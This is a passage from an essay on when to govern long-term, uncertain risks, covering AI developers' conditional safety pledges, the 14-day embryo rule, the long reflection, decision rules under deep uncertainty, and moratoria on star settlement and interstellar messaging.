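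Some AI developers have made similar if-then commitments, promising particular safeguards or a pause if their models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic published an early version in 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge thus became weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. A defender could reply that one company's pause in a close race would mostly help less careful rivals, so the original pledge was a mistake and Anthropic corrected it. Outsiders could more easily tell a correction from an excuse if companies said in advance what evidence would justify loosening a commitment.

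### The 14-day rule

Embryo research provides an unusually clear case of a limit set before anyone could reach it. After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new techniques. Its 1984 report recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

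The limit has a biological basis. Around day 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the body's layout begins to form. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it isn't yet an individual. But the Warnock committee didn't claim to have discovered when a person begins. Other bodies had suggested different limits, including 17 days, and three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. The majority wanted a definite limit that would reassure the public, and 14 days is easy to count.

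At the time, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for close to the limit, since embryos usually survived for about a week. Parliament wrote the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which bars research on an embryo once the primitive streak appears or 14 days have passed, whichever is earlier. Breaking the rule is punishable by up to ten years in prison. By 2016 at least a dozen countries had similar laws, and others relied on guidelines.

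In May 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported that they had kept human embryos developing for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped because of the 14-day rule, although the New York team faced guidelines rather than a federal law. That same week, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues argued in *Revisit the 14-day rule* that it was time to reconsider the limit.

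Scientists have good reasons to want to go further. Between about the second and fourth weeks, the embryo forms its main layers of tissue and begins to form organs, and many pregnancies fail around this time. Researchers can study later stages using tissue donated after abortions, but they have very little material from these weeks. In 2019 two Chinese teams kept monkey embryos developing for about 20 days, so similar experiments on human embryos may be possible.

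In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion and said that specialist reviewers could consider individual projects if local law allowed them and the public broadly supported them. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024. British law still appears to set the limit at 14 days in 2026, and no country seems to have written 28 days into law.

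The case is encouraging for supporters of early limits, because a dormant rule passed its first real test. Setting the limit early probably helped, because in 1984 no scientist had to abandon a working experiment. The limit may also have made it politically possible to allow embryo research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned such research. The bill ran out of time, and five years later Parliament approved research under licence and within the 14-day limit.

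Critics can point out that the rule hardly restricted researchers for 32 years, and that scientists began to press for change as soon as it did. The moral arguments about twinning and the primitive streak were the same in 2016 as in 1984. But the limit was a compromise between those arguments and the benefits of research, and the benefits of allowing a third week had become much more realistic. It seems reasonable to revise a compromise when one side changes. People who accepted embryo research only because they believed the limit would stay in place might still feel cheated.

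Nobody knows what scientists would have learned since 2016 without the rule, because nobody has done the experiments. The rule may have held back research before then as well, if scientists saw little point in improving techniques that they would have to stop using at day 14.

The people who wrote the rule also couldn't foresee what people would later want to regulate. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble embryos without fertilising an egg. In 2023 a team in Israel described models that resembled a 14-day human embryo in many respects. British law doesn't clearly cover these models, because Parliament wrote it with embryos in mind and counted the days from fertilisation.

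A star treaty would be harder to enforce than the 14-day limit on embryo research. Embryo researchers depend on licences, funders and journals, and even the New York team had a reputation to lose. A country that launched settlement probes might not need anyone's approval. The 14-day limit was also tested after only three decades, so we can't infer from it whether a rule would hold after lying dormant for three centuries.

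### The long reflection

Some philosophers want humanity to postpone almost every irreversible step. Toby Ord proposes a three-phase strategy in *The Precipice* (2020), excerpted in *What is existential security*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. It would then work out what kind of future is best, during a period Ord calls the long reflection. It would start to pursue that future, perhaps by settling the galaxy, only after the reflection.

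Ord guesses that the reflection should last centuries or more, and he expects life and progress in most areas to continue meanwhile. People would have to be confident about the broad shape of what they wanted before each "bold and potentially irreversible action", but they wouldn't have to settle every moral question. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people working on these questions for 10,000 years.

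The main argument for waiting is the danger of value lock-in, since people can think hard about ethics and still defend slavery, as Aristotle did. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that settlers leaving today might take factory farming.

Even people who agree about slavery and factory farming could choose badly, because plausible moral theories disagree about which futures are good. Suppose settlers could create a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit of welfare each. This would be a trillion units better than creating nobody on a view that adds up welfare, but a trillion units worse on a view that counts only how far each life is above or below a threshold of 2 units. The settlers would want to know which view was right before they started.

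MacAskill also argues that the wait would be short compared with what might follow. If humanity lasts a billion years, waiting 10,000 years would be like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life choosing a career.

But humanity could die out while it reflects, so Ord wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe first. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk continued each century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years of reflection. With a yearly risk of one in 100,000, it would have a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years. As a rough guide, if a thousand years of reflection would make the future 10% better, and settling the stars at once would end the risk, then the reflection is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about one in 10,000.

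### Hanson's objection

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Robin Hanson argues that irreversible change is far more common than Ord's proposal allows for. Within a few decades, many people's small, correlated choices can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, without anyone taking a bold step that an authority could forbid. The spread of the car is a fair example, since nobody decided to rebuild most of the world's cities around it.

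Hanson says an authority would need far more intrusive powers to prevent this sort of change for centuries than to stop nuclear war or deflect asteroids, and he thinks it would deserve the name "world government". The people living under it would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think of it as ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and an arrangement created to avoid lock-in might itself become permanent. Humanity might then lose more than it would have lost through most of the changes the authority had prevented.

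Ord himself warns that a single world state could increase existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or locking in bad values. He would prefer the bare minimum of binding international rules needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. Hanson argues that these minimal rules might control nuclear weapons but couldn't hold back ordinary social change.

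*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay by Stocker that Hanson cites, adds that people would have to make some of the biggest decisions before the reflection could start. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, and whether to have one is the kind of question people were supposed to reflect on. Stocker also expects the pause to break down. If the first group to explore the galaxy could gain a great deal, each group would have a reason to leave early, and the more likely it seemed that somebody would leave, the less reason the others would see to stay.

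Isolation could also make people think worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world fail at war, trade and engineering, and that without such pressure, ideas might spread because they are flattering or fashionable. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and many would use moral arguments to demand a larger share. MacAskill would let people move fairly freely between societies, partly because their choices are evidence of which societies are better. But he also suggests that rules may be needed to keep any one country from becoming too populous, which could force the most attractive countries to turn people away. The essay concludes that moral reflection should happen alongside economic growth and settlement. It admits that Ord and MacAskill may not want to stop growth, and that it may be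 criticizing a crude version of their idea.

### Postponing less

Defenders of the long reflection sometimes reply that a fairly static society needn't be strange or oppressive, since technology changed very slowly for most of human history. That doesn't fully answer Hanson, because nobody had to enforce the slow pace in the Stone Age. During a long reflection, someone would have to stop people who knew how to live longer or edit their children's genes from doing so.

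A better reply is that people could let most changes happen and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. That line would still be hard to draw. With enough money and effort, people can reverse almost anything short of extinction, so the rule-makers would have to decide how hard a change must be to reverse before they forbid it. The rule would also be harder to enforce if many people could break it. Millions of parents might want to edit their children's genes, and only an intrusive authority could stop them all. For at least the early years of interstellar travel, though, an authority might need to watch only a few launch sites.

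Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, to allow more thought about especially important actions. A temporary ban on settlement probes would fit that description fairly well. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord has since explained that he didn't mean the long reflection as an exact proposal. The paper also calls a thousand-year freeze untenable.

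That essay also expresses the hope that AI could do much of the thinking, so that a few years might bring more progress than a thousand years of unaided human effort. A pause that short would be much easier to enforce. Stocker had considered a similar idea and calculated that a planet-sized computer could repeat all the thinking humans have ever done almost instantly, but he objected that people might still make irreversible mistakes while building it. He also doubts that there is a single best way to live for anyone to find, however fast they think. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* worries that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against experience, and so would prefer that humanity reflect while expanding.

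In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes the long reflection as only one version of "viatopia", his word for a society on course for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. It might have little risk of catastrophe, good ways of settling disputes, and many options still open. *Why viatopia is important* discusses a related proposal, in which people would delay major decisions step by step, for example by repeatedly extending a global constitutional convention as they found more to think about.

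Repeated extensions would remove the veto that worries Hanson, because the delay would end unless people agreed to continue it. But they would also make long delays hard to sustain. If people had to renew a ban on settlement probes every 20 years, and each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the ban would have a 39% chance of lasting 200 years and a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand. A single lapse might be enough for somebody to launch. Requiring a large majority to end the ban would make it last longer, but a minority could then keep it forever. That danger is easier to accept for a ban on probes than for a general halt to irreversible change, because people living under the ban could still change nearly everything else.

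## How to decide when to govern

A government can't say how likely a ban on settlement probes is to do more good than harm, but it still has to decide whether to adopt one. Officials with good probability estimates can compare the average outcomes of their options, and American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) says this practice overlooks harms whose probability nobody can estimate with reasonable confidence. Decision science has no agreed method for analysing uncertain catastrophes.

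Theorists have proposed several rules for deciding when to govern. The earlier ban-or-wait example helps compare them. In it, an activity is worth 60 units if it is good and −100 if it is bad and nobody stops it. A ban is worth 0, or 50 if it is provisional and the government repeals it after learning that the activity is good.

### Expected value with a range of probabilities

A planner can still compare options by expected value but use a range of probabilities, as Mogensen does, and prefer one option only if its expected value is higher across the whole range.

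Suppose the chance that the activity is good is between 40% and 60%. As before, an attempt to stop a bad activity fails 30% of the time, people learn the truth during a ban 80% of the time, and repeal fails 20% of the time. Waiting is then worth between 1.8 and 21.2 units, and a provisional ban between 12.8 and 19.2. She can rule out a permanent ban because both options are better across this range. She can't choose between those two, because waiting is better only if the chance that the activity is good is above about 57%.

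Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this kind of range "bounded uncertainty" and recommends looking for the break-even point. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it even if it doesn't know where in that range the benefits fall. Here the planner needs to know only whether the true chance is above or below 57%.

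The method is less useful when the range is very wide, as it probably is for other stars. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought a political scientist could always be persuaded to give the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on the number. Sunstein also notes that an agency ought to compare the costs and benefits of delay before postponing a decision until better data arrive, but it usually lacks the data for that too.

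Expected value can also be unusable if harms don't become unlikely fast enough as they get worse. Suppose a disaster ten times as bad is always a tenth as likely. Disasters of each size then add the same amount to the expected harm, and the total grows without limit as the planner considers bigger ones. Cai cites the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem", under which the premium for avoiding a risk of this general kind could be infinite.

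### Maximin and the precautionary principle

A planner using maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Waiting can end in −100, if the activity is bad and the government fails to stop it. Neither ban can end below 0, so she picks a ban. She has reason to choose the provisional one, because in this example it never does worse than the permanent ban and sometimes does better.

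Maximin can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 units and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires the first because its worst outcome is 1 unit better, even though the second option's best outcome is 8 units better.

Some writers treat maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The principle comes in many strengths. The Rio Declaration's version is fairly weak, since it says only that uncertainty doesn't justify delay. A stronger version came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

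Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all. There are such risks both in banning claims on stars and in not banning them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, often by assuming that nature is benign and new technology isn't.

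The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual reply, that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers and that the risks of regulating and not regulating are rarely equal. With asbestos, for example, people fell ill while regulators waited for proof. The reply is weaker for a star treaty because nobody has shown whether regulating or not regulating is riskier.

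Sunstein considers the weak version trivial, on the grounds that everyone already accepts it. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees. He reads it as excluding any decision rule that would lead to inaction just because probabilities are missing. His reading would rule out waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis of a star treaty, but it wouldn't tell anyone what to do instead.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more defensible version in 2006, building on John Rawls's work on justice. He thinks people should follow maximin only when four conditions hold:

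- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's version avoids much of Sunstein's objection because it applies to far fewer cases. It doesn't clearly apply to the ban-or-wait example, where a good activity would bring 60 units that somebody presumably wants. It is also hard to apply to star settlement, because people disagree about whether the second condition holds. Some think settling the galaxy would be the best thing humanity ever did, and others would happily do without it.

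The fourth condition, that a threat be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy, also causes problems. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on it. The condition is necessary because anyone can invent a catastrophe to support either side of the argument, but it is least reliable for distant problems. In 1900, a sensible official would have considered a bomb that could destroy a city a far-fetched fantasy.

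Philosophers also disagree about why the worst case deserves extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from a general policy of giving worse outcomes more weight, even when their probabilities are known, and argues that the second is a better basis for precaution. People who adopted a provisional ban only because they disliked not knowing the odds would lose their reason for it once they learned the odds, but people who follow the general policy might keep it.

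### Minimax regret

An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. A planner using minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table assumes the worst luck in each case, so attempts to stop a bad activity fail, and a provisional ban on a good activity stays in place.

| Choice | Activity is good | Activity is bad | Largest regret | Largest regret if a good activity is worth 600 |
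|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never govern | 60 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait, then decide | 60 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| Provisional ban | 0 | 0 | 60 | 600 |

With the original payoffs, minimax regret and maximin both lead to a ban. If a good activity is worth 600 units instead of 60, a planner using maximin still chooses a ban because the worst cases haven't changed, but a planner using minimax regret waits.

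She drops the ban as soon as a good activity is worth more than 100 units. Her decision therefore depends on the largest benefit anyone has imagined, but nobody may have imagined the largest benefit of a poorly understood activity. An unimagined disaster matters just as much, because she would go back to the ban if a bad activity could do 1,000 units of harm.

The result also depends on how she treats chance. If she trusts the earlier estimates of how often stopping, learning and repeal succeed, she can average over success and failure and worry only about whether the activity is good or bad. With the original payoffs, the largest regret is then 28 for the provisional ban, 37 for waiting, 60 for the permanent ban and 100 for never governing.

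Adding an option that the planner would reject can also change her decision. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to expand the activity, worth 120 units if the activity is good and −200 if it is bad. The planner rejects the programme because its largest regret is 200. But adding it raises the largest regret of a ban from 60 to 120, while that of waiting stays at 100, so she now waits instead of banning the activity. This is a problem for long-run decisions, because the list of options is almost certainly incomplete.

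Minimax regret sometimes favours intervention. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water, and the lake's death would do 12. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would work, the lake would recover by itself, or it would die regardless. The worst outcome is 17 units of harm if the chemical is added and 12 if it isn't, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could turn out up to 7 units worse than adding the chemical, while adding it could turn out only 5 units worse than doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks maximin is the properly precautionary choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Chisholm and Clarke, who prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

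### Robust satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough without searching for the best one. In robust satisficing, the planner decides what would be good enough and picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions.

Suppose the activity is equally likely to be good or bad, and repeal fails 20% of the time. If the planner wants an average of at least 5 units, waiting meets this target if the chance of failing to stop a bad activity is below 44%. The provisional ban meets it if people have at least a 25% chance of learning the truth while the ban is in force. The ban looks more robust at this target. But if she wants at least 22 units, the ban can never meet the target, while waiting can if its chance of failure is below about 7%. If the target is 0, even the permanent ban always meets it.

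So a lot depends on where she sets the standard, and people who disagree about a star treaty will probably disagree about that too. Comparing the widths of the ranges also comes close to assigning probabilities, which she was trying to avoid, because treating a 75-point range as better than a 44-point one makes sense only if the values in each range are about equally plausible.

### Searching for ways a policy could fail

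All these decision rules start from a finished table of payoffs. In practice, much of the work lies in building the table and improving the options in it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 report from the research organisation RAND, suggest asking which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests instead of asking what the future will bring. Their method, robust decision making, runs roughly as follows:

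1. Planners and the people affected list the uncertain factors, the actions available and the results they care about, and build a model that connects them.
2. They take a candidate policy and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of different futures, without first deciding how likely each one is.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the policy to cope with those conditions, run it again, and compare the strengths and weaknesses of the policies that survive.

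In the ban-or-wait example, the planners might count waiting as a failure whenever its average outcome is worse than a permanent ban's. If the activity is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting fails when the chance that a bad activity becomes too entrenched to stop is above the 56% calculated earlier. If the activity has only a 40% chance of being good, that threshold falls to 33%. If it has a 70% chance of being good, waiting never fails. The planners would learn that entrenchment is the main danger, and could limit how large the activity may grow in its first period.

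RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in part of Southern California. They found that the agency's long-term plan was most vulnerable if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change hit imported water harder than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could see this weakness without agreeing on how likely a drier climate was, and could look for ways to adjust the plan if those conditions appeared.

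In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend policies with built-in means of adjustment. Their climate example is a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall without costing too much.

The search can find only failures that the model can produce. If nobody has thought of a disaster, simulating a million futures won't reveal it, and the large number may make planners overconfident. The method is better at broadening planners' view of uncertainties they already recognize than at revealing new ones.

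### A hundred climate models

In a much larger application, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published parts. They found the best path for cutting emissions under each model, tested all 100 paths in every model, and ranked the paths by minimax regret.

The winning path eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When the researchers changed only the decision rule, giving every model equal probability and maximising the average result, the date came nearly thirty years later. Peak warming on the winning path averaged 2.2 degrees and did not exceed 2.6 in any model, compared with as much as 5 degrees across all the combinations.

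Most of the difference arises because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes around four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst case. The result doesn't depend only on the worst case, since minimising average regret also led to zero emissions in 2050, with a slower move to removing carbon from the air afterwards.

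This is good evidence that averaging models can hide a reason to act early, but weaker evidence for 2050 as a date. Most of the highest regret comes from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the result depends heavily on including them. The researchers left out tipping points, which might justify faster cuts. They also had few alternative estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and a wider range might have increased the regret from cutting too fast.

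The study helps less with deciding when to govern than its result suggests. Each path is fixed at the start, so nobody in the model can adopt a provisional rule or wait for evidence. Rennels and colleagues say their analysis does not cover learning or sequential decisions. The study also relies on a fairly well-understood problem, in which cutting emissions reduces warming whichever model is right, whereas nobody has even one comparable model of star ownership.

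### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

With adaptive pathways, planners decide the order of future actions and what would trigger each one, but don't fix all the dates. The best-known example is the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods.

The planners first worked out how much the sea could rise before each existing defence became inadequate. They then listed ways to improve or replace each one, such as higher walls, changes to the barrier or a new barrier downstream, and checked which early choices would rule out later ones. Their main assumption was a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but they also looked for options that could cope with up to 2.7 metres.

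The planners chose indicators to monitor, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the defences and development on the flood plain. For each major action, they set a decision point early enough to leave time for planning and construction. If a new barrier must be ready by 2070 and would take 30 years to approve and build, the decision is due by 2040. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decision is due earlier.

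The plan let the government wait until it knew whether it needed a new barrier before paying for one. The Environment Agency has also revised the plan in response to experience, and in 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier by 15 years, to 2050. The hardest test will come at the switching point, when a government will have to decide whether to pay for a very expensive structure.

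Signposts can be hard to interpret, even on the Thames. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than usual, but mostly because of river flooding, not the sea. A planner who had treated the number of closures as a measure of sea-level rise would have acted too soon.

The method suits the Thames because the sea rises slowly, people can measure it, and engineers know several remedies. It works poorly if the danger arrives with less warning than the remedy needs. It also has the same weakness as robust decision making, because people choose signposts for the changes they have thought of. An unexpected change may still show up in the measurements, but the map may not include a suitable action.

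### Questions that decide a case

No decision rule is good enough to apply mechanically to a distant problem. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a related point against Gardiner, arguing that a handful of different practices from navigation captures people's ideas of precaution better than any single principle. A planner can still ask some questions whose answers would change what she should do:

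- Does anyone know which way the rule will push? If not, she needs some other reason for it, such as a near-term benefit or the options it keeps open.
- Will it last until it matters? A dormant rule also has to survive the first time that somebody powerful wants to break it.
- Is a window closing? If people could adopt the same rule later, there is much less reason to adopt it now.
- Can people undo it? She should compare this with how easily they could undo what would happen without it.
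- Will waiting teach anyone anything? It may not, and a ban may prevent some kinds of learning but not others.
- Who will decide later? Better information helps only if the people who have it also want a good outcome and have the power to act.

Someone deciding whether to govern now has to weigh the answers for and against, not just count them. If the chance to act will soon pass, that can be a strong reason to adopt a temporary rule, but it is a weak reason to adopt a permanent one that might be harmful. And if waiting will teach people a great deal but leave the decision to whoever owns the first probes, she may prefer a less informed decision that more people have a say in.

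### Who owns distant stars

A detailed code for owning other solar systems does badly on most of these questions. Nobody knows whether any particular scheme would be good on balance, and the code might go untested for centuries. Little is lost by waiting, and people nearer the time should know much more about the probes and the settlers. The code would also be hard to undo if it had given anyone a valuable share.

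The case for waiting therefore depends on noticing when settlement is getting close. Governments could follow the Thames model and watch for signs such as a machine that copies itself from asteroid material, or a probe that can slow down on reaching another star. If a treaty takes 30 years to negotiate, governments can wait for the first of these signs if launches come 50 years after it, but not if advanced AI shortens that gap to five years.

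That possibility is a reason to agree beforehand on narrower measures that don't require deciding who should own a star. One is a temporary pause on settlement launches. Another, which 80,000 Hours suggests but calls speculative, is for countries to require that uncrewed missions can respond to messages from Earth after launch. This would make mistakes easier to undo, but a correction would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star system, and whoever controlled the transmitter would have a great deal of power over the settlements.

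### Messages to other civilisations

People have been sending deliberate radio messages to the stars for decades, and no treaty clearly forbids it. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send one towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. In 2015 a group of scientists and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more. In 2017 a group used a research radar in northern Norway to send music and a short scientific tutorial towards Luyten's Star, which is only about 12 light-years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s.

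Here too, nobody knows whether a rule would help or harm. Contact with aliens might bring knowledge that humans would never have found alone, or it might attract something dangerous. 80,000 Hours thinks intelligent life is probably so rare that we needn't prepare to meet it, but still suggests that people think together before broadcasting powerful messages, since contact "isn't guaranteed to go well".

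Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can already send a message to aliens, and nobody can recall it. In the ban-or-wait example, a provisional ban does better than waiting if a bad activity cannot be stopped once it starts, but not if it is easy to stop, as a claim to an unreachable star would be. The example is not evidence about real aliens, but the same reasoning favours a provisional ban on messages and waiting to regulate star ownership.

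Astronomers can also keep learning while they wait to send messages to other civilisations, by searching for signals and for signs of life on other planets. A moratorium on sending messages would prevent them from learning how another civilisation responds, but they couldn't safely learn that by trial and error.

The risk that one group will act alone also supports a moratorium. If ten groups could each send a message, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that sending one is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will send it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A moratorium would let more people take part in the decision, and it would be fairly easy to enforce while only a few sites have suitable transmitters. Enforcement may become harder as the equipment gets cheaper.

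Gardiner's conditions fit a temporary moratorium on interstellar messages better than a permanent one. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. People would give up little by waiting 20 years to send a message whose reply might take centuries. The condition that the threat be realistic is doubtful, because a hostile civilisation would have to exist, notice the message and be able to do harm across interstellar distances.

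A moratorium on messaging other civilisations would be futile if a nearby one has already noticed us. Supporters of messaging argue that silence is pointless because television and radar signals have been leaking from Earth for decades, but a beam aimed at a chosen star is much easier to detect than stray television. Powerful radars support their argument better, although they usually point at a given part of the sky only briefly. A workable rule would probably exempt the radars that track asteroids, since banning them would create its own danger.

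A permanent ban is much harder to defend. If every civilisation listens and none sends, they could all wait forever. Sunstein's worry about losing "miracles" applies here, because a permanent ban could prevent contact that might be worth more than anyone can now imagine.

Anyone proposing a moratorium would therefore have to say how it ends. The discovery of life on a nearby planet would be an obvious reason to reconsider it, but would increase both the hope of a useful reply and the risk of a dangerous one. Unless both sides agreed beforehand whether such a discovery should end or extend the moratorium, each would probably claim it as support.
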